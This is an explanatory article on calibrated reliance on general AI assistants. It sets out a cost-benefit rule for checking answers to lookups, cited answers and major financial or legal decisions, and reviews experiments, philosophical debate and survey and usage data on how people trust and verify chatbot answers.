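# When to rely on a general AI assistant: quick lookups, cited research and major financial or legal decisions

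## What does it mean to rely on an AI answer to the right degree?

A general AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose. It differs from a product built for one regulated job, such as managing investments. It answers a cooking question, a choice between dishwashers and a worry about a pension in much the same tone. Some of its answers are wrong, but they rarely look wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. Users therefore have to decide how much to rely on each answer, and they can err by acting on a wrong one or rejecting a right one.

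### Where an answer comes from

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that a developer trains on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. Training leaves traces of that text in the model's numerical settings, so the model can answer "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru without opening any document. Such an answer arrives in seconds, but it has no source that the reader could open, and it cannot reflect anything that happened after the developer collected the training text.

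An assistant can also search the web, read some of the pages it finds and use them to write an answer with links. OpenAI's *Web search* (2025) presents this as the way to get information on current events and niche details missing from the training data. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also ask it to search. Links are usually the easiest way to tell that a search took place, but they are still worth opening because language models sometimes fabricate sources.

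The slowest route is a longer research run, which OpenAI calls "deep research". OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that the user states the outcome they need, ChatGPT proposes a research plan, and the user can change the plan before the work begins or interrupt the work later. ChatGPT then produces a structured report with citations or source links. UCCS's *What Is Deep Research?*, a university help page, says this usually takes several minutes. It compares getting a quicker answer to asking a colleague a question at their desk, and deep research to sending them to the library for an afternoon.

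People want different things from these answers, and the assistant produces them in different ways. A *lookup* is a question with a short factual answer that the person can check quickly, such as how hot the middle of a roast chicken should get. The answer is a single number that food-safety agencies publish. A *cited answer* is one that the assistant writes from web pages or documents, with links to them. Someone who asks which of three dishwashers is quietest and breaks down least might get four paragraphs with links to test reports and shops. A *major decision* is a choice that would be harmful and hard to undo if it went wrong, such as whether to move a workplace pension into a private fund.

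These categories overlap, because a lookup is a type of question, a cited answer is a type of answer, and a major decision is something the person does afterwards. "How many days do I have to appeal against my dismissal?" is a lookup, but a wrong number could lose the case. The stakes, meaning what the person could lose by acting on a wrong answer, depend on the action rather than on how simple the question sounds. The assistant doesn't necessarily put more effort into questions with higher stakes. It may answer the pension question from training in seconds and spend ten minutes on the dishwashers.

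### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief that the assistant's answers will serve the person's purpose, while reliance is acting on an answer, whatever the person believes about it. This distinction draws heavily on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, control systems and other machines. Lee and See class trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the machine, and reliance as behaviour. The person's intentions come between the two, and many factors besides trust can interfere at that stage. An operator may trust a machine but still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

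Trust and reliance can differ in ordinary life as well. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, while another may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust a little differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, but it also separates trust from acting on advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only .425. What people said accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. A survey in which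 people say they trust an assistant is therefore only limited evidence of what they do with its answers.

### Too much, too little and calibrated

Researchers worried about people relying too much or too little on machines long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people handle automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, as when an operator stops monitoring a machine that then fails. Disuse meant neglecting a machine that would have helped, and they traced much of it to false alarms. For example, people may take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off when they make toast. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result.

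Lee and See open with cases of too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See's remedy was *calibration*, a match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. They added that good trust is also specific to a particular function rather than to the machine as a whole. Because a general assistant will answer questions on any subject, a single level of trust for all its answers will be too high for some subjects and too low for others.

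*Overreliance* on an AI answer means accepting it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on AI answers more where they are more often right.

The first two definitions judge a single outcome, while calibrated reliance describes a policy, and even a person with an excellent policy will sometimes accept a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It seems clearly sensible for the person to defer to the AI when unsure, but if the AI turns out to be wrong, a definition based only on the outcome counts the deference as a mistake. Fok and Weld ask whether it was "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly. They prefer to judge the person's strategy, which should be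 to defer if they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and not otherwise.

People can learn when to override an AI only if its errors follow a pattern. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can err in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. If the errors are random, Schemmer and colleagues explain, the most accurate strategy is to always follow the AI if it is better on average than the person, and never follow it if it is worse.

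All of these definitions are harder to apply to long answers. The dishwasher comparison may have the right noise levels but one outdated price, in which case neither "accepted a wrong answer" nor "accepted a right answer" describes what the reader did. Passi and colleagues point out that most, if not all, of the research assumes an output is either fully right or fully wrong, and for this reason they think the strategy-based definition suits generative AI better.

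### How experiments measure reliance

A person who gives the right answer after seeing the AI's right answer may have changed their mind because of the AI, or may have been going to give that answer anyway. To tell these apart, experimenters have the person answer first, then show them the AI's answer, then let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 used this kind of design.

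Schemmer and colleagues derived two rates from it. Both exclude questions where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the person didn't have to choose between their answers.

- The *correct-switch rate* starts from the questions where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the AI's answer. (Schemmer and colleagues call it "relative AI reliance".)
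- The *correct-refusal rate* starts from the questions where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person refused the AI's answer and kept their own. (Their term is "relative self-reliance".)

Here is an invented example with ten true-or-false questions. The AI is right on six of them and the person, working alone, on five.

| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Questions | What the person does next | Right at the end |
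| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 2 | Keeps the answer | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Switches on 3, stays put on 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Stays put on 2, switches on 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The correct-switch rate is 3 out of 4 (75%), and the correct-refusal rate is 2 out of 3 (67%). The person finishes with seven right answers, compared with five on their own and six for the AI. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when, as here, the person with the AI does better than either would alone.

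Neither rate means much alone. Someone who always took the AI's answer would have a perfect correct-switch rate, a correct-refusal rate of zero and a score of six, while someone who always ignored the AI would have the opposite rates and a score of five. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two by dividing the rate of switching to helpful advice by the rate of switching to harmful advice. The example gives 75% divided by 33%, or 2.25. A value of 1 would mean that the person was as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and so was not telling good advice from bad.

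The table also shows why overreliance figures from different experiments are hard to compare. The person ended up with the AI's wrong answer on two of the four questions the AI got wrong, so one could report overreliance of 50%. But on one of those two the person had made the same mistake unaided. Count only the questions where the AI talked them out of a right answer, and overreliance is one in three. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that counted in the broader way and ten that counted in the narrower one. (The other two used a third scheme.)

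### Why the AI in experiments is wrong so often

In many of these experiments, the experimenters deliberately make the AI perform far worse than it would in normal use. Schemmer and colleagues had people sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a model that was 86% accurate, but picked the reviews so that the model was right on only eight of the 16 each participant saw. Bo and colleagues gave participants equal amounts of good and bad advice from a language model, and warn that the results do not reflect the model's real accuracy. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, used an AI that was wrong less often, on 12 of 40 cases.

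Measuring the correct-refusal rate takes far fewer questions when the AI is often wrong. The rate can be measured only on questions where the AI is wrong and the person's first answer was right. If the AI errs on 5% of questions and the person alone gets half of those right, one question in 40 qualifies, so collecting ten such cases from one participant would take about 400 questions. With an AI that is wrong half the time, it would take about 40.

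So these experiments are a reasonable way to find out whether people notice errors, but a poor guide to whether people *should* defer to an assistant that is mostly right. Suppose a person would get half of all questions right alone and has the same 75% correct-switch rate as before. They answer 100 questions with an assistant that is right on 96. On those 96, they start out right on 48 and wrong on 48, and they switch on 36 of the ones they had wrong, which leaves 12 wrong. On the four that the assistant gets wrong, they start out right on two. Even if they keep both of those answers, they finish with 86 right, when accepting everything would have given them 96.

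The same doubt applies to the measured results. Participants who saw only the model's advice in the hotel-review experiment had a correct-switch rate of about 30%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as severe underreliance. But nobody had told them how accurate the model was, and it was right on only 50% of the reviews they saw. They scored 55.5% unaided, so always following it would have lowered their score. Had the model been right at its usual rate of 86%, the same reluctance would have led them to miss many correct answers.

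The experiments also differ from ordinary use in other ways. Of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven that used a simulated AI and 20 that relied on lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to their own lives. The answer-first design is a little artificial too, because people often ask an assistant before they have formed any view. Bo and colleagues defend it by arguing that crowd workers who see the advice straight away have little reason to engage with the question, which can artificially raise overreliance. It's hard to say what overall effect these distortions have. Frequent errors may make participants warier than they would be at home, where an assistant that has been right for weeks gives them little practice at catching a wrong answer.

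## How much checking does a question deserve?

Checking an answer costs something, even if only a minute, and most checks only confirm that the answer was right. Someone who checked everything would lose much of the time the assistant saves them. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *L*, the loss from acting on it if it is wrong
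- *d*, the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one
- *c*, the cost of the check in money, time and effort

Someone who acts without checking loses *L* with probability *p*. Their expected loss, meaning the average over many such questions, is *p* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* every time, but an error now gets through only if the check misses it, which has probability *p* × (1 − *d*). Their expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking is cheaper when

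*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the value of the check. Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the *break-even error rate*, *c* / (*d* × *L*). If answers of this kind are wrong more often than that, the check is worth doing.

### Three worked cases

All the numbers in these three cases are invented for illustration.

Someone asks how hot the oven should be for cookies. A wrong answer would ruin a $5 tray, and finding a second recipe takes about $1 worth of time. Someone else asks which dishwasher to buy and gets a cited answer. A bad choice would cost them $200, and reading the linked test reports takes $5 worth of time. A third person asks whether to move $50,000 of savings into a fund for 20 years. A mistake would cost them $20,000, and a paid adviser charges $300 for an hour but catches only half of the errors.

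| Case | Chance wrong (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Chance of catching it (*d*) | Cost (*c*) | Worth of the check | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | 5% | $5 | 0.9 | $1 | $0.23 | 22% |
| Cited answer | 10% | $200 | 0.8 | $5 | $16 | 3.1% |
| Investment | 5% | $20,000 | 0.5 | $300 | $500 | 3.0% |

The dishwasher and investment answers are worth checking, but the cookie answer isn't. The cookie and investment answers have the same error rate, so knowing how often an assistant is wrong isn't enough to decide whether to check it. The investment puts a hundred times as much money at risk as the dishwasher, but their break-even error rates are almost equal because checking the investment costs 60 times as much and misses more errors.

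The conclusion about the lookup changes easily if the check costs less or a wrong answer does more harm. If the person can check the temperature in a few seconds, at a cost of $0.10, the check is worth making. If the question is how hot the middle of a roast chicken should get, a wrong answer could make a family ill. With a loss of $500 and a $1 check, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.2%.

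Checking is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists things that make it slower and more expensive in poorer regions: unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and few local reference sources. Gaps in the training data can also make the assistant less dependable there, so the people who most need to check its answers may also find it hardest to do so.

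### What a check can and can't catch

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way when they choose between relying on an AI, verifying its answer and doing the task alone. They noted that an AI's explanation saves no effort if checking it is as hard as doing the task. If the dishwasher comparison came with links to three 40-page test reports, checking it might not be much easier than researching dishwashers from scratch.

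A check is also worthless if its result wouldn't change what the person does. Someone who will buy the cheapest dishwasher regardless of noise gains nothing by checking the noise figures. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven AI models on this in 324 invented collaborations, with every probability and cost specified so that the best choice could be calculated. In one, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. In 17 others, neither of the available tests would have reduced later costs, but one model, Claude Sonnet 5, still bought a test in 15 of them.

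People probably overestimate *d* most often by using a check that repeats the original error. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with outside sources, regenerate it or ask the assistant to explain its reasoning. But the last two checks rely on the same model. If the model learned a wrong figure in training, it may well repeat that figure and justify it fluently.

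The value of a check depends on how often it disagrees with the first answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, the second will catch about 95% of the first one's errors. If the second repeats 60% of those errors because both were trained on the same web pages, it will catch only 40%, even though it is just as accurate overall.

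*Why Double-Check?* (Woodard, 2022) gives two examples of checks that avoid this problem. A student who has solved an equation substitutes the answer into the original equation instead of solving it again the same way. Biologists who have seen a structure with a light microscope look for it with an electron microscope, which depends on different physical processes. The equivalent for a fund's fee would be to look it up in the fund's own documents.

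A second assistant may be a better check than this reasoning suggests. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who could use both a chatbot and web search, and found that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, while traditional web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who consult several assistants may be more careful in other ways. But a second assistant may also help because it answers the exact question, while a search leaves the person to find the right page and interpret it.

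A person who catches an AI's error may still lose out if they have no better answer. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could answer alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. The model multiplies the benefit of catching a wrong answer by the chance that the person's own answer is right. If the investor would find the right course only 60% of the time after learning that the advice was wrong, the value of the check falls from $500 to $300, which is what it costs.

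Checks can also lead people to abandon right answers. Suppose the adviser wrongly rejects 2% of good recommendations, and each of these mistakes also costs $20,000. The adviser then catches an error in 2.5% of all cases (half of 5%) but rejects a right answer in 1.9% (2% of 95%). The net benefit is 0.6% of $20,000, or $120, so the $300 check is no longer worth making. False alarms matter more as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject.

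### Losses that last and feedback that comes late

The rule treats a 5% chance of losing $20,000 as the same as a certain loss of $1,000. This is reasonable for someone who faces many such choices and could absorb one loss, but not for someone with $25,000 in total. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth hurts about equally whatever they start with. On that assumption, the investor with $25,000 should be willing to pay up to about $890 for the check, rather than $500.

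If a decision is easy to reverse, *L* is only the cost of reversing it. With free returns, a bad dishwasher might cost the buyer $30 in wasted time instead of $200. The check would then be worth $2.40, and the buyer could reasonably skip it and return the machine if necessary.

Someone who ruins a tray of cookies learns that afternoon that the temperature was wrong, but someone who chooses the wrong fund may not find out for 20 years, and even then a rising market may have hidden the mistake. An AI's long record of good recipes is weak evidence that its pension advice is sound, so the person has to learn mostly from checks. In Biswas's simulation, too, people learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, while unverified use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression. The first few checks in an unfamiliar area are therefore worth more than *p* × *d* × *L*, because they also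 inform decisions about later questions.

### When the user doesn't know the error rate

Hardly anyone knows *p* for the question in front of them. Published error rates cover some kinds of questions, but they are averages over test sets, and the rate for a particular person's question may differ.

The person only needs to judge whether the assistant's error rate, *p*, is above or below the break-even rate. For the cookies, the break-even rate is 22%, and most people could be confident that the assistant gets a smaller share of oven temperatures wrong. For the investment, it is 3%, and few people could be confident that the error rate is lower. Someone who thinks the error rate for the investment question is equally likely to be 1% or 9% can use the average, 5%, because the value of checking rises in proportion to *p*. Since 5% is above the break-even rate, they should check.

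They could also estimate *p* by checking a sample. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends matching the amount of checking to how each tool tends to fail. It advises students to check every reference that a model generates from memory. When a tool extracts data directly from a paper, checking a quarter of the items, including some of each type, is enough for most research purposes.

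Sampling works much better for high break-even rates than for low ones. An assistant that is wrong 26% of the time would get through ten checks without an error about one time in 20. So ten clean checks are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 26%, but poor evidence that it is below 3%. Reaching the same confidence about 3% would take 99 clean checks on similar questions, and nobody makes that many pension decisions.

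### Why high stakes don't mean rejecting the answer

An assistant can still be worth using when the stakes are high, because people have to decide somehow and the alternative may be worse. Suppose the assistant would be wrong about the fund 5% of the time and the person's own guess would be wrong 15% of the time. With $20,000 to lose, the expected losses are $1,000 and $3,000. With $200,000 to lose, they are $10,000 and $30,000. Raising the stakes increases both expected losses, but the loss from guessing is still three times as large.

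Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal version of the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working it out alone. A right decision brings a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out costs effort. Comparing the expected results, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort / (reward + penalty)

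If the effort is worth $5 and the reward and penalty add up to $50, the last term is 10 percentage points. The person should then accept the AI's answer even if their own would be up to 10 points more likely to be right. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to misaligned incentives. That seems right for an employee who saves effort while the employer bears the loss. But someone choosing their own dishwasher bears both the effort and the loss, so accepting the AI's answer may be sensible.

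With $5,000 at stake instead of $50, the effort term shrinks to 0.1 points. When the stakes are high, saving effort is therefore no longer a good reason to rely on the assistant, and the choice depends on who is more likely to be right. If the assistant is, the person should still prefer its answer to their own, though they will often have good reason to check it first.

Rejecting the advice and doing nothing isn't always safe either. If the investor leaves the $50,000 in an account that pays no interest, 3% annual inflation will take away nearly 45% of its buying power over 20 years. But waiting a week may do no harm, and an assistant's mistakes may be worse than the person's own. For example, a bad tip could wipe out savings that too much caution would only have shrunk. In such cases the person should compare the size of the losses as well as how often they happen.

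### Splitting a major decision into parts

The $300 check on the investment was expensive and weak partly because it treated the advice as a single answer. Most financial and legal advice mixes factual claims, calculations and judgements, which need different checks.

The fund's fee is one fact that matters. Suppose the assistant says the fund charges 0.5% a year when it really charges 1.5%. If $50,000 grows by 5% a year before fees, the higher fee costs the person about $21,000 over 20 years. But the person can find the true fee in the fund's documents in a couple of minutes.

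The next table divides the 5% chance of error among three parts of the advice. The numbers are again invented, each error costs $20,000, and at most one part is wrong.

| Part of the advice | Chance wrong | Check | Chance of catching it | Cost | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact: the fund's yearly fee | 2% | Read the fund's documents | 0.95 | $2 | $380 |
| Calculation: what the fee costs over 20 years | 1% | Redo it in a spreadsheet | 0.9 | $5 | $180 |
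| Judgement: the person can do without the money for 20 years | 2% | Ask a paid adviser | 0.4 | $300 | $160 |

The first two checks cost $7 in total and catch 56% of all the errors, more than the adviser caught for $300 when checking everything. After those checks, paying the adviser to review only the judgement is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake there is above 3.75%. The chance could easily be that high for someone with an unstable job or poor health. Judgements are also harder to score as right or wrong, because they depend on what the person wants and how much risk they can bear.

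Splitting covers only what the assistant included in its answer. If the person's old pension came with a valuable guarantee that they would lose by moving, every sentence in the answer could be true and the advice could still be terrible. A good adviser may notice the omission, so the table probably understates what the $300 buys. Asking the assistant what could make its recommendation wrong is a quick extra check, but it may overlook the guarantee again.

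### Do stakes change what a person knows?

Philosophers were debating a similar problem long before chatbots. In Keith DeRose's bank cases (1992), a couple plan to deposit their pay on a Friday afternoon, but as they drive past the bank they see long queues. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In the first case the deposit isn't urgent, so he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow and suggests going home. In the second, a large cheque will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday, and his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. He is as confident as before, but he admits that he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

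The checking rule explains his change of plan without using the idea of knowledge. His chance of being wrong and the trouble of going in are the same in both cases, but he would lose much more in the second if he were wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether he is right to stop saying that he knows.

DeRose's answer is contextualism, the view that what people mean by "know" depends on the situation of the person using the word. "Know" usually requires more evidence when more is at stake for the speaker, so the husband can be right both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) contrasts this with the view, held by Jason Stanley and others, that a person's practical interests affect whether they know something. On Stanley's view, if an assistant gave a quiz player and a dismissed employee the same correct appeal deadline, the quiz player might know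 the deadline while the employee, who has a case to lose, did not.

According to the traditional reply, classic invariantism, stakes change how much evidence people should seek before acting, but not how much they need to know something. Stewart Cohen, another contextualist, objects that this makes people say strange things. In one of his examples, two travellers with an important meeting in Chicago hear a passenger say, from a printed itinerary, that their flight stops there. It would be odd for them to agree that the passenger knows this but that they need to check further.

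Woodard thinks it is reasonable to know something and still check it. Someone can know that they locked the door and still go back to try the handle, because knowledge doesn't require certainty and a check can make them more confident. John Hawthorne and Stanley had suggested that a person who knows the coffee pot is off shouldn't go back to check it. On Woodard's view, people might sensibly believe an assistant's answer and check it anyway. *Verification Without Distrust* likewise treats checking as routine rather than as a sign of suspicion.

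Several teams have asked ordinary people about cases like these, and the results depend heavily on the question. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and Stich, 2019) reports a survey of 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, in which stakes made no difference to whether people said the character in a bank case knew. Porter and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, studied 17 populations in 11 countries and also found no effect when they fixed the evidence and asked whether someone knew. Stakes did matter when they asked how much evidence the person would need, such as how many times a student must proofread an essay before knowing that it has no typos. Defenders of the traditional view can say that such answers show what people think about checking, not about knowledge.

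In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) asked participants to imagine saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then getting a phone call. After an unrelated call, 7% took the claim back. That rose to 53% when they learned that a missed deposit would be a disaster, and to 95% when they heard evidence that the bank might be closed. In a second experiment, which included only people who had themselves chosen to say that they knew, 43% took the claim back when the stakes rose.

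Shurakov considers this a serious challenge to the traditional view. It is harder to dismiss than the answers about proofreading, because participants withdrew a claim to know. But the person on the phone was a worried partner who had just explained how bad a mistake would be. Some participants may have heard "do you stand by that?" as a request for a guarantee, and people can reasonably refuse to guarantee something they still think they know.

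## What do people say they trust assistants with, and what do they ask them?

A large Gallup survey in spring 2026 found that most US adults lack even "some" confidence in AI as a guide to managing money. But Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 21% of US adults had used a chatbot for money or taxes in the previous seven days, and 21% for a legal question. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to give accurate information.

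### Trust and use in money advice

Gallup ran its survey with Edward Jones, which sells advice from human financial advisers. It asked 5,075 adults aged 21 and over which sources of financial guidance they had used in the past year, and how confident they were in each source's expertise. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters had sought guidance. Of those, 73% had done their own internet research and 35% had asked family.

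| | Professional advisers | AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance-seekers who used them | 32% | 18% |
| All adults who used them (three-quarters of the row above) | about 24% | about 14% |
| All adults with at least some confidence in them | 79% | 30% at most |
| All adults with a great deal of confidence in them | about 25% | 3% |

Some news reports misstated which group the figures describe. *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (InvestmentNews, 2026) gives the 18% as a share of all US adults. The headline of Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, makes the same mistake, although the article gets the group right. The headline also adds that "another 70%" don't trust AI, as if users and doubters were separate people. Gallup asked everyone the confidence question, so some users may also be doubters.

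Gallup found that more adults had some confidence in AI than had used it for money matters, so every user could have had some confidence in it. The totals therefore don't show that people use it without trusting it. They do show that most people trust human advisers but few consult them.

A UK survey gives better evidence that some people use AI without trusting it. In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there, commissioned the survey of 5,026 adults with a bank account. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of the people who had used AI for their finances or to shop for a financial product, 57% called such tools a reliable source of financial information or advice. The other 43% did not, though some of them were neutral or unsure rather than distrustful.

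### What people trust an assistant to do

The FCA also asked about several things an AI tool might do well or badly. The same people gave very different answers:

| What the AI tool would do | UK adults who trust it or call it reliable |
| --- | --- |
| Explain things clearly | 57% |
| Give useful guidance | 53% |
| Provide reliable financial information or advice | 26% |
| Provide accurate information (trust "completely" or "a lot") | 19% |
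| Avoid giving misleading information | 16% |

These answers can be consistent, since someone may find an assistant's explanation of annuities clear and useful but still expect it to get a tax threshold wrong now and then. Of the 16% who used AI for personal finance tasks, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information, which fits this view, though 61% also had it suggest what they should do.

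How much people care about a chatbot's uncertainty also depends on the subject. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least monthly. Respondents rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. The share who rated this as important was 79% for health, 77% for law, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trips, and 42% for role-playing and games.

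This question measured the wish for a warning, which is not quite the same as distrust. A person could think an assistant is equally accurate on recipes and employment law, but want a warning more for law because a mistake there would do more harm. That would fit the checking rule, in which the chance of an error and the loss from it are separate. The 59% for everyday needs also makes sense, because a warning takes almost no effort to read.

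People don't always separate how likely an answer is to be right from how much they need it to be right. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar systems. One respondent said they trusted the information 100% if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. Needing a correct answer doesn't make the answer less likely to be correct, but perhaps this person's important questions were also harder, or perhaps by "trust" they meant willingness to act without checking.

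Surveys about AI in general can exaggerate how much people distrust assistants on serious subjects. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 80% of Americans were comfortable with AI that finds the fastest route through traffic, but only 20% with AI that approves or denies mortgages. Mortgage applicants can't ignore the bank's decision the way drivers can ignore a suggested route, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of whether people would ask ChatGPT to explain a mortgage.

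### How often people say they check

Of the 1,000 AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed, 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they verified some. Their most common methods were to look for more information online, read the sources the chatbot provided and see what other people had written. They seldom compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was.

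When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure the information was accurate for their own use, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it, and 39.8% were testing how accurate the AI was. Only 38.9% said the subject was important or high-stakes, though they could choose as many reasons as they liked. Stakes may matter more than this suggests, since people who wanted accuracy for their own use may have had an important question in mind.

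Ryser and colleagues got a very different result: 38% said they always verified, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The two samples differed, and Ryser and colleagues recruited partly through their own university, where people may be used to checking sources. They also showed participants an example of a false answer, which may have made some of them more careful in what they said.

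But differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap between 1.4% and 38%. Warren and colleagues asked separately how often people took each of seven steps, including talking to an expert and asking the AI for a confidence rating. If they counted as "always" only the people who always took all seven, it is surprising that even 14 qualified. That standard would exclude someone who looks up every answer online but never talks to an expert, although that person "always verifies" in the ordinary sense.

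A quarter of the participants in the German-speaking study said that how much they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One was more likely to check an answer when an error would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject or when the answer seemed illogical. This is close to the checking rule, because people are more likely to miss an error in a subject they know less about, and an answer that seems illogical is more likely to be wrong. Others said they didn't check simple facts or general knowledge.

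The FCA's figures show less sign of this adjustment. Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 75% of those looking at savings accounts and 78% of those looking at investments said they then compared the AI's advice with other information. Only 13% of the investors had spoken to a real person at a financial firm, compared with 21% of those buying vehicle insurance. Only 630 people answered across all products, so the groups were small and differences of a few points mean little. Still, the gap would probably be larger if people checked much more carefully when choosing investments.

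All of this is self-reported. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified AI output but also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. They may have meant that they always check facts and figures, and not thought of a summary as something to check. Others may want to appear careful.

Even honest survey answers reveal little about how well people check an assistant's work. Someone who asks the assistant "are you sure?" after every answer can truthfully report checking everything, though this will miss many errors. Surveys also don't show whether people checked the particular answers that were wrong, or changed their minds after checking. To find out, researchers need to watch people at work. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often left an AI's links unopened.

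### What the companies' records show

AI companies can see what people ask without relying on users' memories. OpenAI regularly publishes data on messages from individual ChatGPT accounts, excluding accounts managed by organisations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates "asking" (seeking information or clarification) from "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task). Asking is the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The leading topics in the second quarter of 2026 were practical guidance, writing and seeking information.

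United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives older figures for these topics. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and seeking information had grown from 14% to 24%. Many lookups presumably fall under seeking information. Practical guidance is a very broad category that includes tutoring, which alone accounted for about 10% of all messages. The categories show a message's topic and purpose but not its stakes, so a question about algebra homework and one about a pension could both count as guidance.

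More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). That is very roughly one in five users, since OpenAI puts the total at more than a billion. OpenAI gave the 200 million figure when announcing a feature that connects ChatGPT to people's bank accounts, and the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI counted.

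Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers and 11% about personal finance. People therefore asked for personal guidance on money in about one in 150 of all the conversations.

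OpenAI's 200 million is a count of people, while Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations. Someone who has 30 conversations in a month, one of them about a savings account, is included in the 200 million, but only one in 30 of their conversations is about money. Anthropic also left out requests for objective information, so it would count "Should I move my savings into an index fund?" but not "What is an index fund?" Major decisions can therefore be a very small share of what people ask and still involve a great many people.

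Surveys also suggest that more people use assistants for information than for advice. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, compared with 20% for medical advice and 15% for personal advice.

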